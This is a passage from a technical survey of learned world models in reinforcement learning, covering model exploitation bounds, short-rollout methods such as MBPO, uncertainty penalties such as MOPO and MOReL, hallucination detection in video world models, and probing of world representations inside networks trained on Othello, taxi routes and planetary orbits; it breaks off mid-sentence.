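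A reversal is impossible if either model is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two models are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies identically. The main theorem shows that any other pair of models is exploitable, provided that the set of policies contains an open subset. Such a set includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best. Limiting the agent to good policies therefore doesn't rule out reversals.

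The proof considers small changes to a policy. The gradient of J is the direction of change that raises the return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and the gradient is (3, 1) in the real environment and (1, 3) in the model. Raising the first probability and lowering the second by the same small amount changes the real return at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2 and the predicted return at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2. Small steps in this direction and its opposite therefore give two policies that the model's predicted returns put in the wrong order. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

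The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. In a finite environment, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere, so the gradients must then point the same way for all policies. The two models therefore rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent.

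The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because it shows only that a reversed pair exists. Training may never reach that pair, and the difference in return may be tiny. In the example above, an agent that follows the model's gradient of (1, 3) also raises its real return, at a rate of 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes most descriptions of a robot's movements. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there may be no reversal, but the paper gives no simple condition that guarantees this.

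### Calculating a safe horizon

The paper also derives a limit on the size of reversals, since small ones may do little harm. It calls a model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in the real environment and the other is better by more than ε in the model. ε is a difference in return, not a prediction error.

The limit depends on the one-step error δ and the effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ). The one-step error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment assign to any set of next states, after any state and action. The effective horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards matter, which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, h is also the maximum return.

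The model is not ε-exploitable if h is no greater than the safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2 + √400) ÷ 2 = 11. A simpler but stricter rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10. Solving the formula for ε gives the largest reversal that is possible at a given horizon:

ε = h − h ÷ (1 + (h − 1) × δ).

| Effective horizon (and maximum return) | Largest reversal, δ = 0.01 | Largest reversal, δ = 0.001 |
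|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 9.0 |

With a one-step error of 0.01, the largest reversal rises from about 8% of the maximum return at a horizon of 10 to about 50% at a horizon of 100. The model would have to be about 11 times as accurate to bring the reversal back to 8% at the longer horizon.

The limit is exact because one environment reaches it. In that environment, an agent earns 1 point per step until it enters a state that gives no points and has no exit. One action is always safe and the other leads to that state 1% of the time, but the model swaps the two. With γ = 0.99, always taking the safe action is worth 100 in the real environment and 50.3 in the model, and these values are reversed for always taking the risky action.

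Ordinary errors are unlikely to combine so badly. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to an effective horizon of 333. At that horizon, a one-step error of 0.01 allows reversals of up to 77% of the maximum return, yet the agent performs well on many tasks. However, δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those that the records don't cover, so a developer usually can't measure it. If a model assigns probability 1 to an agent passing through a solid wall, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The formula therefore gives almost no assurance about untried actions.

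Lowering γ also makes the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.003% of its value, so the agent effectively ignores it.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, avoid this cost by separating the length of a rollout from the agent's planning horizon. Their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), works as follows:

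1. The agent acts in the real environment and records each step.
2. An ensemble of networks, similar to the one in PETS, learns from the records.
3. The software picks recorded states at random and lets the current policy act in the model for k steps from each. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
4. The standard method SAC trains the policy and the value estimates on the predicted steps, making 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

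Short rollouts can together cover a 1,000-step task from beginning to end because they start from recorded states, some of which come from late in an episode. The value estimates account for rewards after a rollout stops.

#### The performance bound

Janner and colleagues first derived a bound for rollouts that run the full length of a task:

real return ≥ predicted return − r_max × [2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π) ÷ (1 − γ)² + 4ε_π ÷ (1 − γ)].

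Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's one-step error on data from the policy that collected the records, and ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from that policy. With γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.01, rewards from 0 to 1 and an unchanged policy, the possible shortfall is 198, which exceeds the maximum return of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

With short rollouts from recorded states, the shortfall has two main parts. The first arises because the recorded states reflect an older policy, and it shrinks as the rollout length k grows because longer rollouts show more of what the current policy does. The second comes from the model's errors and grows with k. In their first version of this bound, Janner and colleagues assumed that the model's error rises steeply as the policy changes, which made the best choice always k = 0, meaning the model isn't used at all.

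They therefore measured how well the model generalises. They trained it on data from one policy and tested it on later policies without retraining. Its error rose as the policies diverged, but it rose more slowly when the model had more training data. This is direct evidence that a learned model can carry over to actions somewhat outside its data. If ε_m′ is the error under the current policy, the bound becomes

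real return ≥ return with short rollouts − 2r_max × [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π ÷ (1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π ÷ (1 − γ) + kε_m′ ÷ (1 − γ)].

By this formula, adding a step to a k-step rollout improves the bound as long as γᵏ × ε_π is greater than ε_m′. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy has changed by 0.10. The best length is then 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.10 or more. So the model is worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. The formula explains the trade-off but isn't a practical guarantee, because the possible shortfall in the 11-step case is about 2,000, compared with a maximum return of 100.

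#### What the experiments found

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. To test whether the model caused this, Janner and colleagues also gave SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no predicted data. On the hopping robot, SAC then learned only slightly faster. Palenicek and colleagues found little benefit from using a model to look ahead when estimating value, so the gain may depend on how an agent uses its model.

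The best schedule for the hopping robot increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Keeping it at a single step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

Janner and colleagues also tested for model exploitation. When they replayed a real 450-step sequence of hops in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion became hard to recognise. But the trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between predicted and real returns for an agent that plans a few steps ahead, and suggests that replanning after every action also helps. Neither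 test involved an agent limited to fixed records.

Short rollouts reduce compounding error but can't make up for a model that is wrong at the first step. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) reports tests of MBPO with one-step rollouts on two sets of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics software. MBPO outperformed SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the set that Janner and colleagues had used. On several of 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC did. The model's one-step error on recorded data settled below 25% on the Gym tasks. It stayed above 25% on the failed tasks and was above 100% for the hopping robots.

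In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced the failure to two details of the model's training. The networks predicted rewards and changes in state together, although the two had very different scales. Training therefore neglected the rewards, so the model predicted rewards near zero and the agent undervalued its actions, which is the opposite of model exploitation. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the predictions less reliable. With both details corrected, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks on which it had failed. Methods that filtered or penalised uncertain predictions had the same faults until they received the same corrections.

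### What short rollouts give up

A model is most useful for showing the distant consequences of an action, and a short rollout stops before many of them appear. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) compares ways of dividing the same amount of computation, such as 100 one-step rollouts, 10 rollouts of 10 steps or a single rollout of 100 steps. The rationale for longer rollouts is that they should produce more varied experience and show what follows from an unusual action. Janner and colleagues note that a perfect model is most effective with long rollouts. Keeping rollouts short to limit the effect of model errors therefore also gives up some of the benefit of an accurate model.

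Shorter rollouts also make the agent rely more on its value estimates, which were the original source of extrapolation error. Suppose a five-step rollout ends in a state that is not in the records and that no rollout reaches at an earlier step. The update rule uses the estimated value of that state, which an agent with fixed records can never correct. Sims, Lu and colleagues say this is why some offline methods fail even with the true simulator.

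Where rollouts start also matters. If a robot's task takes hundreds of steps, a short rollout from the beginning ends before the robot succeeds or fails. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in generated video and starts some rollouts near critical moments, especially those where the current policy has failed. Rollouts from the beginning of the task accumulated errors early and sometimes showed physically impossible successes. *WoVR+* (2026) keeps this method for longer tasks. The method needs recordings of these critical moments, so it can't start a rollout in a situation the robot has never reached.

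## Detecting and repairing a world model's errors

Short rollouts limit how far an error can spread, but they don't show which predictions are wrong. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent never sees a bad plan fail. A developer can make such an agent avoid predictions that look unreliable. If the developer can collect new data, they can also find and correct the model's errors.

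### Making the agent avoid uncertain predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from MBPO, the short-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues, and change the reward that the agent receives for a predicted step to

r̃ = r̂ − λ × u.

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ is the penalty's weight. MOPO's model is an ensemble like the one in PETS, and u is the largest spread of outcomes that any of its networks predicts.

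*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) detects likely errors in its world model by comparing four networks' predictions of the next state. If the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent cannot leave and where it loses κ points at every step.

Suppose a robot is choosing between a familiar step and an untried leap, and a single number, its speed, describes the next state:

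| | Familiar step | Untried leap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Spreads predicted by the four networks | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 1.5, 0.5 |
| MOPO's reward with λ = 1 | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Next speeds predicted by the four networks | 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0, 3.1, 2.4, 2.9 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| MOReL's decision with a threshold of 0.5 | Continue | Go to HALT |

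Without a safeguard, the leap looks better by 1 point. MOPO makes it look worse by 0.3 points, though with λ = 0.5 the leap would still score higher, at 2.25 to 1.9. MOReL is much stricter. If κ = 3 and γ = 0.99, reaching HALT is worth −3 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −300, so hardly any reward could make the leap worthwhile. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer penalty, because the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

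The right λ depends on the robot and the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tried several values with recordings of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy exploited the model's errors. At 2.0 or above it became too cautious, and 1.0 worked well.

In MOPO, if u is always at least the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return never exceeds its real return. The policy that MOPO finds then does at least as well as any other policy π, minus 2λ times the discounted total of u that π would collect in the model. The guaranteed return is therefore high if some good policy stays where the model is accurate.

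In practice, u has no such guarantee. Chua and colleagues had already warned that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary for inputs unlike its training data, which is where the penalty matters most. MOReL's disagreement measure misses any error that all four networks share. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that penalties of this kind identified prediction errors well but were less accurate at recognising data far from the records. Both can be true because the model's error in those tests did not always grow with distance from the records.

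### What the safeguards achieved

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots, scored so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Yu and colleagues' results on 12 of its datasets average 4 for SAC, which has no world model; 24 for MBPO, which has a model but no penalty; and 37 for MOPO, which has both. The model therefore contributed more than the penalty. Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64 for MOReL and 55 for CQL, which has no world model and instead lowers the estimated value of untried actions, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't require a world model.

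Another experiment by Yu and colleagues says more about extrapolation, because the agent had to do something that the recordings didn't show. They took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewarded the agent for jumping as it ran. They also took recordings of a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead and rewarded the agent for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns under the new rewards:

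| | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded attempt | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| Best method without a world model | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| World model without a penalty (MBPO) | 2,971 | 14 |
| World model with a penalty (MOPO) | 4,017 | 2,531 |

On the jumping task, MOPO earned more than twice the reward of the best recorded attempt. This is good evidence that a world model can guide an agent to useful behaviour outside its data. On the other task, the model helped only with the penalty, and then only slightly.

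MOReL's results also suggest that its safeguard works. The policy's return in the model with the HALT state closely followed its real return and never greatly exceeded it. Without the HALT state, performance on three of four robots often fell after a few hundred updates, a sign of model exploitation. MOReL's performance still depended on its data. On the hopping robot, it earned a return of 3,642 when it learned from the records of a partly trained policy and 2,354 when it learned from the same amount of random behaviour. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can find a near-optimal policy if the data misses the states and actions that the best policy needs.

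*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, but the agent then receives no reward instead of a large penalty.

### Why a perfect model made some agents fail

Sims and colleagues question why penalties like MOPO's work. If they work by steering the agent away from wrong predictions, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need them. To test this, the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator. Every uncertainty penalty then drops to zero, so all the methods that differ only in their penalty become the same algorithm. The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, the best of these methods at the time, and for RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose:

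| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model → true simulator | RAVL, learned model → true simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 → 7.7 | 115.5 → 103.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 → 17.2 | 90.6 → 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 → 71.5 | 103.1 → 101.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 → 72.2 | 78.7 → 76.4 |

MOBILE's score collapsed on five of the nine datasets. It changed little on two of the three half-cheetah datasets and fell by about a fifth on the third.

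Short rollouts cause the problem because they can end in states whose value estimates are never corrected. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states, which a rollout can reach at its last step but no policy can reach earlier. If the estimate for such a state is too high, the error spreads to earlier states, and the policy begins to favor actions that lead to the edge-of-reach states.

Two checks support this explanation. In one failed run, predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to account for the agent's value estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real rewards. Sims and colleagues also built a simple 30-step task in which a point moves across a plane. The agent practised with 10-step rollouts in a perfect model, yet it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary place at the edge. Correcting the value estimates only at edge-of-reach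 states, which made up 0.4% of the states visited in training, solved the problem.

A developer can't make that correction in a real task, because it requires the true values. RAVL instead trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′).

Suppose three networks estimate the value of a state they have trained on heavily as 29, 30 and 31. The minimum, 29, is close to their average. At an edge-of-reach state, where their estimates have never been corrected, they might give 12, 40 and 55. The minimum is then 12, so the agent has much less reason to seek out that state.

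Sims and colleagues found that the usual uncertainty penalties tend to be high where the value networks disagree. The penalties may therefore have worked on D4RL largely by steering the agent away from edge-of-reach states, so a higher score with a penalty doesn't show that the penalty detected the model's errors. However, the learned models for these robots are very accurate. Where the model is poor, an agent may need protection against both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

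### Warning signals for video world models

To find out whether a warning signal detects prediction errors, researchers have to compare predictions with what really happens. Hansen and Wang did this on a large scale with MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded attempts at 210 simulated tasks, from robot arms to Atari games. The recordings total 427 hours of video and include every action and reward. Every task also has a working simulator. They trained their 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

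They distinguish three kinds of hallucination in such a model:

- **Perceptual:** the model misreads the image before it predicts anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalized:** the predicted future looks plausible but hardly depends on the agent's action. Shuffling the actions then makes the predictions little worse.
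- **Scene-diverging:** a rollout drifts into something impossible, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Their three warning signals need no examples labelled as right or wrong:

1. The software turns the predicted code into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the code has changed. A distorted scene tends not to survive the round trip.
2. The model produces each frame by refining random noise in several steps. The software measures how much the prediction is still changing in the later steps.
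3. The model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise, and the software measures how much the results differ.

All three signals rise with the amount of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by that amount. On 9,000 clips that the model had not trained on, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, where −1 would mean that a higher signal always went with a worse rollout.

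A second test, using AUROC, gave less favourable results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. For scene-diverging hallucinations, the three signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. A developer who only wants to predict that kind of failure could measure motion instead. The signals were more useful for action-marginalized hallucinations, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

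### Repairing the model with better data

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of coverage, and they test two remedies. The simpler one is to pick a task at random during training, rather than a frame, so that every task gets the same weight. Picking frames at random rarely shows the model the tasks with little video, because the 20 tasks with the most video supply 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least supply 0.7%.

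They trained the model further in this way, which improved its rollouts by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared error in the pixels. Some of that gain may come from the extra training. They didn't report a version with the same extra training and the old sampling throughout, but they did change the sampling for each half of the model separately. Changing it only for the image encoder and decoder improved rollouts by 0.42 decibels, and changing it only for the predictor improved them by 0.68. If the effects of the two sampling changes add up, the extra training contributed about 0.22 decibels and the new sampling about 0.66.

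Resampling can't help with a task that has no recordings. For the ten held-back tasks, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new attempts per task in each of five ways. In one, the software simulated several plans in the world model and carried out the one with the highest round-trip signal, to get data where the model was weakest. They retrained the model on each set of attempts, then had the agent plan with it and scored the agent from 0 to 1. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

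| New data | Score on the ten new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No actions at all | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert program | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All five sets together | 0.390 |

Using the warning signal gave about 90% of the score from expert data, without an expert. But these scores come from three episodes per task, so chance could account for some of the differences. On ten tasks that the model already knew, training on all five sets gave a score of 0.308, lower than the 0.384 from human play alone, even though the five sets included the human play. The rise from 0.276 to 0.325 is therefore weak evidence.

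Data from idle or random agents lowered the score, even though it made the model's image predictions far more accurate. Such data rarely includes the states a successful agent passes through. So a developer who checks only the quality of the predicted video could choose a model that is worse for planning.

### Whether coverage explains the errors

Some of Hansen and Wang's evidence strongly supports their claim. Before retraining, their encoder and decoder reproduced images from the new tasks very badly, scoring 17 decibels compared with 39 on familiar tasks. Another developer's encoder and decoder, trained on far more varied images, scored 37 on the new tasks. After retraining on data from those tasks, Hansen and Wang's scored 38. Poor coverage in the training data therefore seems to be the main cause of perceptual hallucinations.

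The evidence that low coverage causes errors is weaker for rollouts. If it did, measures of coverage should predict which rollouts go wrong. The distance to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.73 for scene-diverging hallucinations, well below the 0.93 for motion, and the number of frames per task had 0.53, barely above chance. Both measures are crude, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little. But the results don't rule out another cause, such as some movements being harder to predict however much data there is.

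In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulations of simple shapes that move and collide according to the laws of mechanics. The models' predictions were nearly perfect within the range of the training data but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data from the same range solved this. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed tended to become slow or fast. A model that had seen red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. The models copied the closest training example, matching largely by colour, instead of applying a rule about motion.

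This agrees with Hansen and Wang about where errors occur, but it limits what a developer can expect from more data. A model that copies the nearest case instead of learning the law of uniform motion needs examples at every speed, so new recordings correct its errors only in the range they cover. Kang and colleagues did find that training on more combinations of familiar objects improved predictions for new combinations, so adding varied data helps more than adding a larger amount of similar data.

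Newer models show a similar weakness. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models do better with a single physical law than with a sequence in which the result of one law is the starting point for another. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply. These results are consistent with models having learned typical movements but not general rules. They could also reflect gaps in the training data, which may have included few such sequences.

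Dreamer 4 learned the effects of actions in some regions of Minecraft and applied them in others, which shows that learned models do more than copy whole scenes. But it had seen videos of every region, so the safest conclusion for a developer is that a world model needs some data from every kind of situation where the agent will rely on it.

### Retraining on the agent's own failures

One way to get that data is to let the agent act and record where it fails. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, did this with a simulated robot arm that has to move a cube to a goal. They trained a planner inside two existing world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. In LeWorldModel, the planner had learned to exploit the model's false prediction that the cube would stick to the arm even when the gripper missed it. A better search can't fix this, because the plan succeeds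 in the model.

In each round of repair, Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the real simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results equally with the original expert data, retrained the world model briefly and then retrained the planner. They ran two rounds and kept the better one for each model:

| World model | Rounds used | Success before → after | Rescaled score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
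| PLDM | 2 | 85.3% → 93.3% | 66.6 → 84.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 1 | 92.7% → 95.0% | 83.4 → 88.6 |

The rescaled score, which Sommer and Schilling call "hard", comes from the same episodes as the success rate. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of them, presumably because the cube often starts close enough to its goal. The rescaling sets 56% to 0 and perfect success to 100, so PLDM's success rate of 85.3% becomes (85.3 − 56) ÷ (100 − 56) = 66.6%. The rescaled score is better for judging how much the planner contributes, but it makes gains look more than twice as large as they do in the success rate.

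The improvement for PLDM is probably real. For LeWorldModel, the improvement is only three or four of each planner's 150 test episodes, so it could be due to chance, although false grasps became much rarer. A second round did not help LeWorldModel. On separate validation episodes, PLDM reached only 83.3% after one round and 90.3% after two, so a single round may not be enough to judge the method. The study also lacked a comparison with retraining on an equal amount of other new data, which would show whether the failures themselves made the difference.

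The procedure suits tasks where the system can fail many times without harm. A simulated arm can miss a cube thousands of times, but a developer can't collect failures this way from a car or a medical device. Sommer and Schilling also used 43,200 simulated episodes per experiment just to choose among versions of the planner. Amigo and colleagues used a similar loop with a humanoid robot, which shows that it can work on real hardware. However, the planner may find new errors in the world model after each round.

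### Correcting a prediction without retraining

When collecting new data isn't practical, software can try to correct each prediction before the agent uses it. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a trained world model and leaves the model unchanged. The world model divides each scene into 196 patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. The researchers train the added network on real pairs of consecutive states. They add random noise to the later state and teach the network to predict the direction back towards the original.

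Given a prediction, the network produces an arrow for every patch. Arrows that are long overall suggest that the predicted state can't follow from the current one. The patches with the longest arrows are the most likely to be wrong, and moving the prediction slightly along the arrows corrects it.

The table gives results for two simple navigation tasks:

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a bad prediction (AUROC, chance 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
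| The same with a simple statistical baseline | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Finding the wrong patches (average precision, chance 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Reduction in error after correcting one step | 6.4% | 3.0% |

A prediction counts as "bad" here if its error is above the median, so half of all predictions are bad. The detection scores measure how well the method separates larger errors from smaller ones, not how well it finds rare, serious failures.

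The method is better at locating errors than at removing them. It can locate them because they are concentrated in a few patches. In long rollouts, a fifth of the patches account for over 80% of the total error. Correction slightly improved nearly every prediction. On the Wall task, correcting every step of a rollout reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step and by 3.5% at the ninth. Correcting only the first step had no lasting effect.

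This approach can't correct some of the error because the network checks only whether a predicted state could follow the current one, without taking the agent's action into account. If the agent moves left and the model shows it moving right into an open corridor, the prediction is wrong but possible, so the arrows don't indicate a correction. Giving the network the action didn't improve detection in these tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues have not tested whether the corrections lead an agent to make better decisions. They suggest using the detector to choose data for retraining, which would repair the model itself.

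## Giving a language model a world model

The agents in the previous three sections used world models to control robots and play games. A language model may develop a world model as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers can also build a separate simulator for the language model to consult before acting.

### Whether prediction is enough

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and founder of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds world models, doubts that learning to predict text is enough. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that large language models are a dead end. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk he gave in Seoul in October 2026. LeCun said predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few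 hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions. He wants AI to learn physical laws and causes so that it can predict the results of actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks reliable behaviour needs an explicit world model.

People learn to drive with far less practice than machines need, but that doesn't show that a separate world model would close the gap. The video models that Kang and colleagues trained on moving shapes also failed outside the range of their data.

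Other researchers think prediction itself can produce a world model, because tracking the state of the world is a good way to predict what comes next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a small network that learned the board game Othello as a compelling example.

### Finding and editing a board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. In new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

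To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data. The retrained network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. It therefore extrapolated correctly to sequences it had never seen, although other openings can lead to some of the same boards.

They then used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white in 1.7% of cases, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player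 to move, not as black or white. A linear probe for those categories was wrong 0.4% of the time.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the internal activity so that the probe read one square differently, and checked whether the network's predictions fitted the edited board. They counted each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Even on boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a fixed direction to the activity at each layer. These edits are strong evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves.

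The network may not rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it computed the complete board. It may use shortcuts late in the game, since empty squares are more likely to be legal moves as the board fills up.

### Taxi routes and a hidden map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

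They propose a stricter test, called compression. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is possible after one is also possible after the other, so a network with a consistent map should accept the same continuations after both. They also test whether the network accepts different continuations after routes that end in different places.

They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. One learned from the shortest routes, one from shortest routes with altered street lengths, and one from random walks through the streets. To simulate detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely:

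| Training routes | Compression score (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

All three networks almost always chose a legal next turn on ordinary routes. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they used correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

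For the random-walk network, that conclusion was wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the stored position so that the taxi appeared to be at a different intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that led to the destination from there in 93% of 200 trials, which it never did without the edit.

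The network failed because it lost track of its location on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their representations overlap. The test routes were much longer than the training routes, and their destinations were typically 32 moves away instead of 9. Late in a ride, if the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the network could mistake that intersection for another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

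An accurate internal map therefore doesn't prevent extrapolation errors if the network can't use it in unfamiliar conditions. The other two networks had less accurate maps, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. They consider training data the most important influence on the map. The Othello results support this. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Random play and random walks cover many situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid.

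### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model with a good grasp of its domain should also be able to use it for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

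F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network predicted the forces poorly. When software searched for a formula that described its predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in every sample, so the task was possible with the right information. The researchers also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten known forces per solar system, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest, but most of the predictions were poor. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says "even for something like basic mechanics", there seems to be a long way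 to go.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues switched to ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

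Their network still did not compute forces when it could see 100 past positions. Instead, it represented the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. It represented forces accurately only when they limited it to the last two positions. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δt,

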